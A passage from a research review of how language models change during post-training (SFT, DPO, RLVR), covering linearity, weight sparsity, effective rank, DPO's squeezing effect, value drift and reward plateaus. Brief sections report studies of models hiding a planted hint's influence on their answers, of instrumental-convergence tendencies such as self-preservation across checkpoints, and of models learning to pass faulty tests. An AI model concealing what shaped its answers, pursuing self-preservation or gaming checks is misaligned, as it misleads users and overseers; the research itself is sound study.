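A late improvement on hard problems could therefore be the slow part of a run in the lazy regime, or it could begin when the model leaves that regime. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model only on hard mathematics problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down and the model began to forget easier problems. So results from a short RLVR run may be weak evidence about a long one.

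### Straight paths through weight space

Several studies of RLVR report a different kind of linearity, in which the weights change at a steady rate during training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, by Wang and colleagues, reports this for both weights and outputs. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reduces the change in each weight matrix to a single direction and tracks how far the matrix has moved along it. For most matrices, a linear fit over time explains more than 98 per cent of the variation in this distance.

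The weights can follow a straight path even when the model isn't linear in them. In the earlier gate example, the weight could rise at a steady rate and the gate would still open along an S-shaped curve. A lazy run also doesn't have to follow a straight path. With a fixed kernel and squared loss, each error decays exponentially, so the weights change more slowly as the model approaches a solution.

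Steady change in both the weights and the outputs is better evidence. If the weights move along a straight line at a constant rate and the outputs also change at a constant rate, then the outputs are linear in the weights along that line. This supports the linearization condition along the training path, but it doesn't show that the kernel stayed fixed, since the kernel also depends on how the outputs respond to weight changes in other directions.

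The straightness also has limits. Wang and colleagues can skip some RLVR steps by extrapolating the weights, but they return periodically to real updates to match ordinary training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* cites work arguing that the path need not be straight even within a low-rank subspace, and recommending a nonlinear predictor to extrapolate it.

### How many weights change

People who argue that reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly often point to how few weights it appears to alter. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training with seven algorithms, including DPO and group relative policy optimization, and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed effectively unchanged. DPO left 81.4 per cent effectively unchanged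 in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and 95.2 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter one. SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

The researchers also retrained models from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. For both DPO and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PRIME, the retrained weights matched those from the first run to within 0.0001. The same weights also tended to change when the researchers varied the random seed. They attribute the sparse updates mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write, and found that penalties for moving away from the reference model had little effect.

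Some of this sparsity comes from the way computers store the weights. Released models usually use a 16-bit format, bfloat16, that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Just above 1, neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart, and near 0.01 they are about 0.00006 apart. Rounding removes any change smaller than half the spacing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore used a test that takes each weight's size into account. They found that RLVR left 36 to 92 per cent of the stored weights unchanged and SFT 0.6 to 18.8 per cent. (Nguyen and colleagues list 69.5 per cent for Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, but in Zhu and colleagues' table this figure belongs to the RLVR model trained from it, and the SFT figure is 0.6.)

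When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, which suggests that many of the "unchanged" weights had received updates too small to store. Longer training also reduces the sparsity. Three RLVR runs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B left 45 to 54 per cent of its weights unchanged, whereas two versions of a much longer run, one trained for more than 3,000 steps, left 36 to 38 per cent unchanged. The longer runs also used more varied data, so length may not be the only cause.

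Zhu and colleagues also examined the weight matrices using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each a strength. RLVR barely changed these strengths and rotated the strongest directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. Models trained with DPO, and agents trained by reinforcement learning to search the web or write software, resembled the RLVR models. The researchers propose that each reinforcement-learning update can change the model's predictions only a little, and they derive a limit on how far the weights can move in one update. This doesn't limit the total movement over thousands of updates.

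### The rank of the updates

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it changes a matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues found that sparse updates still had more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. By contrast, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that the single strongest direction in each update accounts for almost all of the gain in reasoning.

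The two findings are compatible. Mukherjee and colleagues counted every direction, however weak, whereas the earlier work measured reasoning scores after discarding all but one. Ye and colleagues report that this direction accounts for only a small part of the update's total size, so they have to enlarge it to the size of the full update to get the effect. The resulting model isn't one that training passed through. The remaining directions also matter for other abilities. In one 7-billion-parameter model, discarding them lowered the score on a safety benchmark from 82.3 to 78.5 per cent.

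### Why small updates need not be lazy

Neither sparsity nor low rank shows that training was lazy. If training changes the weights by Δ, then to second order the output becomes

f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ⟨∇f(θ₀), Δ⟩ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For training to be lazy, the last term has to be small compared with the one before it. This depends on the direction of Δ and on how sharply the output curves in that direction. The number of weights that changed doesn't settle it, and neither does the rank of the change.

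An attention head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives each a weight of 0.001. A rank-1 change in the matrix that scores the tokens can raise one token's score by 7. The head then gives that token 52 per cent of its attention, whereas the first-order expansion predicts 0.8 per cent. Low-rank training can therefore switch a head from doing almost nothing to copying information from a particular token. This change is far from linear, but that does not settle whether it creates a new mechanism or re-weights an old one.

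Dense updates don't rule out lazy training either. In a very wide network, every weight can move a tiny amount while the linear expansion stays almost exact. The evidence that the two large SFT runs were not lazy is that the expansion failed to predict them, and the number of weights they changed adds little to that evidence.

### Which kinds of post-training look lazy

Fine-tuning most plausibly stays in the linear regime when the run is short, the task is narrow, the learning rate is low, and the prompt resembles pretraining, but even then it depends on the task. In the SST-2 experiments with 64 examples per class, a linear model explains nearly all the improvement, so looking for developmental stages would probably be wasted effort. On MNLI, with the same model and number of examples per class, it explains about a third of the improvement.

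Large-scale SFT on reasoning data is the clearest case of fine-tuning outside the lazy regime. This case removes the mathematical objection to stages in SFT, but it isn't evidence that stages occur, because a run can move far from its linear approximation through steady change, without any structure forming in a bounded interval.

RLVR runs of ordinary length seem much closer to linear than that kind of SFT, though the missing baseline makes it hard to tell how much of their improvement the linear term explains. Longer runs on problems that are hard for the starting model are better places to look for stages, because the approximation began to fail there. The weight measurements suggest that DPO resembles RLVR, but they can't establish that DPO training is lazy. Establishing that would require linearizing a DPO model and checking how much of its change in preferences the linear model reproduces.

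## What checkpoints show during instruction tuning and preference optimization

Most tests of linearity compare a model before and after a training run, but a developmental stage would happen during the run. Developers rarely publish checkpoints from the middle of SFT or DPO, so Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reran both steps from a public recipe and saved their own checkpoints for *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They applied the same measurements to pretraining, so the results can be compared directly.

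### Effective rank and eigenvalue decay

Li and colleagues gave each checkpoint 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage. Each passage then corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The covariance matrix of these points has an eigenvalue λᵢ for each independent direction, equal to the variance along it. If pᵢ is that direction's share of the total variance, the effective rank is

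RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

This is the exponential of an entropy. It equals the number of dimensions if the variance is spread evenly, and approaches 1 if a single direction has almost all of it. A second measure, αReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink when sorted from largest to smallest, by fitting λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). With only four directions, the two measures are related like this:

| α | Eigenvalues | Shares of variance | RankMe |
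|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 48%, 24%, 16%, 12% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | 70%, 18%, 8%, 4% | 2.4 |

### Three phases in pretraining

In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, the pretraining loss fell almost steadily while the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The rank first fell rapidly as the representations collapsed onto a few directions. In the next phase, which Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking", it grew two- to threefold. In the last, "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrated in the strongest directions again. The pattern appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in intermediate layers as well as the last.

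To link the phases to behaviour, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an n-gram model. This model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the pretraining corpus and predicts whatever followed it there. On the test questions, 72 per cent of these stretches were four tokens or shorter, so close agreement means a language model is reproducing short-range statistics. Agreement rose during the expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce a fact without answer options, most of the improvement came during the compression. The researchers attribute this to better use of distant context, though accuracy may exaggerate how sharply the ability appeared.

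They reproduced all three phases in a toy model with a linear feature extractor and a linear output layer, trained with cross-entropy. The phases appeared only under two conditions that also hold for language models: some classes were much more common than others, and the features had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When either condition was missing, the effective rank only rose and then levelled off.

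When both conditions hold, the model first separates the common classes, and its features line up with the output weights. The representation then expands as the model becomes more confident about those classes. When the rare classes begin to separate, no spare dimensions are left, so the model encodes them along directions it already uses. Mathematically, the strength σ of each direction grows at a rate gσ, where g depends on the current errors. Stronger directions therefore tend to grow faster, but the effective rank falls only if g is also larger for them, because with equal g each direction's share of the variance would stay the same.

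The turn from expansion to compression is a reasonable candidate for a developmental stage because it recurs across models while the objective stays the same, although nobody has identified its mechanism. The initial collapse is a weaker candidate because it coincides with the scheduled rise in the learning rate. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may also go through further expansion and compression late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

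A model with a lower effective rank can still rely on directions other than its strongest ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten directions in Pythia-1B, its SciQ accuracy fell from 84 to 23 per cent, roughly the same as guessing among four options. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85 per cent.

### The reversal between pipeline steps

For post-training, Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. Its effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. They suggest that DPO raises the rank because its loss has the same form as the loss in contrastive learning, which trains a network to separate a matching example from a non-matching one. Contrastive learning has a similar effect on vision models.

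The rise and fall are not evidence of a developmental stage within a pipeline step, although they resemble the last two phases of pretraining. The effective rank moves in one direction throughout each step, so no interval within a step stands out. It reverses only where developers replaced DPO with RLVR, which changed both the data and the objective. The pattern also might not recur, because Li and colleagues studied one post-trained model family and couldn't repeat its training with several seeds. The toy model isn't evidence of a stage either, because its analysis assumes that the network starts by giving every class the same probability, which is far from true of a pretrained model.

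The evidence on behaviour is also indirect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B separately on two datasets, Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm. A language model then judged each pair of fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts. The win rate of the Anthropic-HH version against the AlpacaFarm version dropped from 14 to 9 per cent with more pretraining. Li and colleagues conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. The checkpoints with more pretraining also had a higher effective rank. But the experiment varied the length of pretraining and didn't track behaviour as the rank rose during Tülu's SFT.

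The RLVR evidence comes from Tülu models tested on a set of competition mathematics problems. The model after 2,400 steps of RLVR did better than the DPO model at pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. At pass@256, the DPO model and an intermediate RLVR checkpoint both did better than the 2,400-step model. This fits the idea that a lower effective rank goes with less varied answers, but Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

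They also suggest that the expansion during SFT is evidence of lazy learning, which is hard to reconcile with the condition that features stay fixed. The last layer's activations are part of the gradient because they determine how each output responds to the output weights. If the gradient stays fixed, the effective rank of those activations should barely change, so a substantial rise would be evidence against lazy training.

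### How one answer affects others during SFT

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, followed the probabilities of particular answers, which shows in more detail what happens within an SFT or DPO run. They start with a single update on a prompt xᵤ and its training answer yᵤ, and ask how it changes the model's predictions for another prompt xₒ. For one token, to first order,

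Δ log π(y | xₒ) ≈ −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ, yᵤ).

G is the error, the predicted probabilities minus the target. K is the neural tangent kernel, recomputed from the current weights. A converts changes in the model's scores into changes in log-probability while keeping the probabilities summing to one. The theory assumes only that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. This always holds in lazy training but can also hold without it.

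In one study, researchers fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and measured the log-probability of several kinds of answer every 25 updates. Throughout fine-tuning, the training answers became more likely and random strings of words became less likely. Paraphrases of the training answers, which were not in the training data, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, as did the rejected answers to the same questions.

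Ren and Sutherland attribute this to two opposing effects. Training on an answer raises the probability of similar answers, but it also lowers the probability of all other answers because the probabilities must sum to one. As the model fits the training data, G shrinks, and the first effect weakens until the second outweighs it. This can't be the full explanation. The whole update is proportional to G, so if G only became smaller, every change would slow down and no curve would turn around. Either A, K or the direction of the error must also change.

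During fine-tuning, the answer to one training question also became more likely as an answer to other questions. This may explain some hallucinations, since a fine-tuned model could respond with material it learned for a different question.

### The squeezing effect in DPO

DPO also trains the model to make rejected answers less likely, which can have a surprising side effect. Suppose there are four possible next tokens, and one large gradient step (size 2, applied directly to the scores) lowers the probability of the least likely one.

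| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 80% | 94.1% |
| Second | 15% | 4.8% |
| Third | 4% | 1.0% |
| Penalized | 1% | 0.03% |

The step raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token therefore gains so much that the second and third lose probability, even though the step didn't penalize them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the model's predictions are already concentrated on a few tokens and the penalized answer is already unlikely. Both conditions are common in DPO, since developers often take the answer pairs from people or other models.

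If the preferred and rejected tokens followed the same context, the upward push on the preferred token would prevent this, because both error terms would contain the same predicted probabilities, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other. But two answers usually diverge after a few words, and their tokens then follow different contexts.

In the experiments, preferred answers became less likely during DPO, though more slowly than rejected ones. Probability shifted to the tokens the model already favoured. The total log-probability of the model's top choices at every position rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). This shift may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

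As a remedy, they trained on both the preferred and rejected answers during SFT, so that the rejected ones were less unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary model, whether ChatGPT or Claude 3 was the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude 3. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to errors that grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply, and reduces it with an optimizer that avoids those regions.

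This theory predicts turning points in behaviour but not developmental stages. A paraphrase can become more likely and then less likely during SFT while the similarities between examples stay much the same, so such a reversal is poor evidence that a new structure has formed. In DPO, the squeeze acts continuously, with no built-in start or end.

A stage would be more likely to appear as a limited period of training in which the influence of examples on one another changes, violating the theory's main assumption. Lee and colleagues saw such changes in their small network, where the influence of one example on another even reversed sign. Ren and Sutherland report that the assumption held in their experiments, but those used small models and few examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same framework to group relative policy optimization.

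### Fast changes early in a run

Some behaviour changes quickly once SFT begins. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved checkpoints every 100 or 500 steps while fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15.

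This change happened within a short interval under a fixed objective. However, it began when the developers introduced new data, and the researchers didn't look for an internal change. A lazy run with a fixed kernel would also change fastest at the start. The different results for WildChat and Alpaca suggest that the model was moving towards the stances in its training data, which requires no new mechanism.

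Bhatia and colleagues found smaller changes when they then applied DPO and two similar methods, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset expressed similar values. But one of these methods, SimPO, still raised support on climate change by 0.27.

Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) also found, in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, that the effect of DPO depended on the data. They too had to retrain a model, Llama-3.2-1B, to get checkpoints from within SFT and DPO. During SFT, the model became more likely to use a passage in the prompt if the passage was short, fluent and worded like the question, but its accuracy did not improve. DPO reversed these tendencies. In Llama-3.1-8B, which had different preference data, DPO instead strengthened the tendency to use passages worded like the question. They found that the direction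 of the change broadly followed the difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

Other apparent transitions have simpler explanations. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) reports that benchmark scores repeatedly rose and fell while a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned to follow instructions. But the model was trained on one dataset and then another, so some of the changes may reflect the switch, and brief ones may be noise. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks a score for how well a model distinguishes the right word from near-synonyms. The score crosses zero after about four epochs of LoRA training, while the loss falls smoothly. At a quarter of the learning rate, it does not cross zero within ten epochs. A gradual change can look like a transition if researchers treat one value, such as zero, as special.

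### Changing the order of the steps

Each pipeline step starts from the model the previous step produced, so a change after DPO could come from DPO itself or from how SFT prepared the model for it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, separated these possibilities by training three base models along five paths. All five began with SFT. One stopped there, one added DPO, one added group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and two added both in opposite orders.

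The training data were survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The researchers varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent. On reworded training questions, every training path exaggerated the imbalance when the models answered directly. If 70 per cent of the training answers were Democratic, for example, the model would give the Democratic answer more than 70 per cent of the time. The exaggeration was weakest when the last two steps were DPO and then GRPO, and much stronger when their order was reversed. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that its sampled answers to a question are nearly all the same, leaving GRPO little difference in reward to learn from.

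The steps also differed in how easily they removed an existing preference. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset brought the model close to neutral from any starting point. DPO on balanced data left it near its original preference, and on some paths that included GRPO, no mixture of answers made it neutral.

Models with similar final preferences could differ in how easily a prompt overrode them. Some models had only one further step after SFT and ended up favouring Republican answers. When the prompt instructed these models to override that preference, those that had been neutral after SFT changed 10 per cent of their answers, while those that had already favoured Republicans changed only 2 per cent. This suggests that training history can affect the stability of a model's preferences even when its current answers don't reveal that history. However, each group included models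 with a range of preference strengths, which may account for part of the difference.

The length of a training stage can matter as well as its position. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model given longer SFT produced less varied outputs and peaked at step 50 of the subsequent GRPO instead of step 250. The SFT checkpoints that scored best before GRPO scored worst after it. In a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the ranking didn't change. An early plateau in reinforcement learning may therefore reflect how long SFT lasted.

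### Checkpoints from the ends of steps

The Olmo 3 developers released checkpoints from the end of each pipeline step for several versions of the same base model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 of these checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

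| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained to reason at length) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (trained to answer directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The same type of step had quite different effects depending on the data and the starting model, and SFT could either lower or raise diversity. SFT left the Think model with 38 per cent of the base model's diversity. The Instruct figure of 62 per cent is misleading by itself, because Instruct started from that Think model, so its own SFT raised diversity.

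These results also give a reason not to treat effective rank, the spread of a model's activations on web text, as a measure of how varied its answers are. The rank rose during SFT in Tülu, whereas answers became much less varied in the Think version of Olmo 3, though the two studies used different models. Karouzos and colleagues found that hiding the reasoning step didn't restore the lost diversity, so the written reasoning was not the cause.

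Dhoot tested four Olmo 3 checkpoints on prompts with a wrong answer planted as a hint. The model followed the hint most often after SFT, nearly twice as often as the base model did. When it followed the hint, it hid the hint's influence in 43 per cent of cases after SFT and in more than half after DPO. That rate changed little after RLVR.

Checkpoints taken only at the ends of SFT, DPO and RLVR can miss large changes in between. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 on 76 tasks for signs of instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue resources or self-preservation as a means to other goals. The rate was 25 per cent after SFT, 38 per cent after DPO and about 12 per cent after RLVR. These figures suggest that RLVR reduced the behaviour, but the rate was 46 per cent at step 200 of RLVR and still 37 per cent at step 350, so most of the drop must have come after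 step 350. The earlier rise from 38 to 46 per cent is less certain because it amounts to only six tasks.

The same limitation makes it hard to date an internal change. Between the OLMo-2 7B base model and the end of SFT, failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 to 58 in 400 attempts, and the accuracy of a linear probe for that information rose from 79 to 95 per cent. The number of failures hardly changed after SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that this doesn't establish when the representation formed. The base model might already have had it in a form that the probe read poorly.

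Researchers can at least use these checkpoints to find which part of the network changed. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models could tell if German texts were written by people or by AI. Post-training made the answers worse on average, although probes could still separate the two kinds of text. In OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, the decline came during SFT. Laubrock joined the early layers of one checkpoint to the later layers of the other and found that changes to the early layers' weights were mainly responsible for the decline.

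In a further experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments of chat messages were reversed. The probes changed little, which fits the re-weighting view. But the experiments can't show whether the early layers changed throughout SFT or within a short part of it.

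## What checkpoints show during reinforcement learning

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit claim that RLVR has phases. It describes "two overlapping phases" in eight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO mostly on mathematics problems. A model first becomes reliable at individual steps such as arithmetic, and then most of its improvement comes from better planning.

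### Planning and execution

To separate planning from execution, Wang and colleagues collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, which include phrases such as "let's try a different angle" and "this leads to". They counted tokens in these phrases as planning and all other tokens as execution, whether in calculations, formatting or ordinary prose.

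They then followed both kinds of token through training. Perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text's tokens low probability, fell sharply on execution tokens and then levelled off. For planning, they measured "semantic entropy", the entropy of how often each planning phrase occurs. It rose steadily in the Qwen models, as did accuracy and answer length. The variety of steps that followed a given planning phrase hardly changed. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 55.6 to 77.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.8 to 83.0 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base.

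Four of the eight models had little or no first phase: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and both vision-language models. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models already have the basic skills. Llama-3.1-8B went through the first phase but never reached the second, and its performance stalled and then declined. So at most three of the eight models clearly went through both phases in order.

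### Whether these phases are developmental stages

All of these measures come from the model's outputs, so the phases don't pass the first working test, which requires a change inside the model. The phases also overlap. In the Qwen models, planning became more varied from early in training, while perplexity was still falling. The "second phase" may be what remains after the early fall levels off, and a fixed kernel would also produce an early fall of that shape.

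Semantic entropy can rise without any new kind of planning. If a model uses one phrase 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If the split becomes 60 to 40, the entropy rises to 0.67 nats, although the model has only changed how often it uses the same two phrases. The re-weighting view would predict this kind of change.

The choice of phrases also matters. The published list includes single words such as "but", "so" and "now", which appear in all kinds of sentences. When Wang and colleagues removed a random 30 per cent of the list, the entropy curves kept their shape, so the shape doesn't depend on a few particular phrases. But curves based on an arbitrary list of common phrases might be just as stable.

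Their own error analysis doesn't fit the first phase well. They asked GPT-4o to sort failed answers by cause and found that planning errors fell more than other errors in every model they analysed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors didn't fall at all, which is odd if the model spent the start of training mastering execution. They suggest that better execution can't correct an answer based on a bad plan. Perplexity measures only confidence, so another possibility is that the model became more confident in its calculations without becoming more accurate.

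Some of the early improvement may merely be better formatting. Wang and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it appeared in the required box, and their execution tokens include the formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded answers both with and without a format requirement. After GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 23 percentage points on that benchmark with the requirement and only 5 without it. On MATH-500, the gains were 13 and 3 points.

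The best evidence that planning matters comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who modified GRPO to give planning tokens 20 per cent more credit in successful answers and 20 per cent less blame in failed ones. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 83.0 to 89.0 per cent, though the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were mixed. But the extra credit applied throughout training, so the experiment can't show that planning matters more late in a run than early. Applying it only before or only after the supposed transition would test that.

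The evidence also has problems on the other two working tests. It compares different models, so it doesn't show whether the phases recur when the same model is trained with another seed. The developers raised the training context length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens when the old limit was cutting off more than 20 per cent of answers, and part of the later growth in answer length could come from that change.

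### Plateaus that depend on the mix of problems

Reward can stay flat for a long time and then jump, even when the training recipe doesn't change. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves when this happens in a simplified model.

Each problem gives a starting state and a list of L operations, each of which turns one of d possible states into another. The model must apply the operations in order, and it receives a reward of 1 only if the final state is correct. The model is a one-layer transformer whose feed-forward layer can already apply any single operation and stays frozen. Reinforcement learning trains only the attention, which starts spread evenly over the operations and must learn to pick the next one.

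Let Δ be the probability of taking a single step correctly, minus the probability of any one unrelated wrong outcome. The expected reward is then about Δ^L, plus a 1/d chance of guessing the final state. The gradient that sharpens the attention is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ), so it is tiny when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

| Δ | Reward, 5 steps | Gradient, 5 steps | Reward, 45 steps | Gradient, 45 steps |
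|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.016 | about 0 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.059 | 0.9% | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.010 | 64% | 0.006 |

(The rewards leave out lucky guesses, and the gradients leave out a constant.)

If training contains only long problems, the model has almost nothing to learn from at the start. SFT avoids this because it corrects every step. Mixing in short problems also helps, because solving them sharpens the same attention that long problems need. How well this works depends on R, the ratio between one problem length and the next.

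If the correct operation's attention score is higher than every other score by q, it receives e^q/(e^q + L − 1) of the attention on an L-step problem. For it to receive half the attention on a 15-step problem, e^q must be 14, which gives it 78 per cent on a 5-step problem. If the next length is 45 steps instead, e^q must reach 44, which gives it 92 per cent on a 5-step problem. By then the short problems are so nearly solved that they provide very little gradient. With 96 states, and a constant C of 5 for how strongly the frozen layer responds to attention, going from 78 to 92 per cent makes that gradient about 24 times smaller.

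Huang and colleagues prove that when R is large, each length goes through a plateau lasting about (L_max/η)d^(C−1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where L_max is the longest length and η is the learning rate. The plateau starts when the model reaches 99 per cent reward on one length and ends when it reaches 1 per cent on the next. The rise that follows is much quicker. When R is a moderate constant, the plateau is shorter by a factor of at least about d^(C²/(C+R)), and the model progresses smoothly from one length to the next.

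These jumps all come from a single process inside the model. Problems of every length rely on the same attention pattern, which keeps sharpening during the plateaus, and reward jumps because it depends on the Lth power of Δ. Someone who watched only the reward might count a new stage for every problem length, even though nothing new had formed since the attention pattern first appeared.

The experiments give better evidence for the plateaus than for the jumps. In a synthetic version with 5- and 35-step problems, reward on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout training. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen models to multiply numbers, testing them every 25 training steps for 1,000 steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90 per cent accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero when it trained only on 5-digit numbers.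 When they mixed all lengths from 3 to 9 digits, the model learned them one after another. When they mixed only 3-, 6- and 9-digit numbers, accuracy had a long plateau on 6-digit numbers and never rose above zero on 9-digit numbers. Six-digit problems were more than twice as common in the second mixture as in the first, so the delay wasn't caused by seeing fewer of them.

The multiplication runs included no internal measurements. They also rewarded an answer only if every digit was right, which makes jumps more likely. GRPO contributes to the plateau because each problem received only eight answers, so if one answer in 1,000 is correct, fewer than 1 per cent of groups contain a success to learn from. The theory also varies only the length of problems. Real problems can be hard because they need rare knowledge or a search for the right approach, which Huang and colleagues say their analysis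 doesn't yet cover.

### A phase transition between runs

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, report a sharp phase transition in RLVR, but it separates one training run from another. They studied what happens when the automatic check makes mistakes. Let J be the proportion of correct answers that the check accepts minus the proportion of wrong answers that it accepts. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward, then in their simplest model of GRPO

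dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)²/σ.

J is the share of correct programs that a set of software tests accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. In this mathematical model, training makes the language model more accurate when J is positive and less accurate when J is negative. For example, J is 0.3 if the tests accept 70 per cent of correct programs and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and −0.1 if they accept 40 per cent of correct programs and 50 per cent of wrong ones. At J = 0, the language model drifts without improving. As long as J is positive, errors in the tests slow learning but don't change the final result. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would with error-free tests. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with different amounts of noise in the reward, accuracy on held-out problems rose for positive J and fell for negative J.

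This is closer to a physicist's phase transition than most of what people call phase transitions in training, because J acts as a control parameter, much like temperature. It isn't a developmental stage, because in the theory J stays fixed during each run and p moves smoothly in one direction, with no sudden change inside the model at a particular step.

However, Rad and colleagues acknowledge that J could change during a real run. If a model learned to write faulty programs that pass the tests, the check would accept more wrong answers and J could fall below zero. Accuracy would then peak and decline while the measured reward kept rising. Developers would not have imposed that turning point, so it could pass the fourth working test. Researchers would still have to find a matching change inside the model.

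### Measurements inside the model

Few researchers have examined the internals of a language model at many checkpoints of one reinforcement learning run. The gridworld agents that showed stages were not language models, and the effective rank in Tülu fell throughout RLVR without an obvious break. Two other studies tracked finer details.

Du and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run, saved every 50 steps from 0 to 600. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They used one dictionary of 12,288 features for all the checkpoints because features from separately trained dictionaries don't match up. They describe the change during training as small and gradual. The overlap between each checkpoint's active features and those of the original model fell steadily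 from 100 to 72 per cent. Only about ten features changed substantially, and those that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting.

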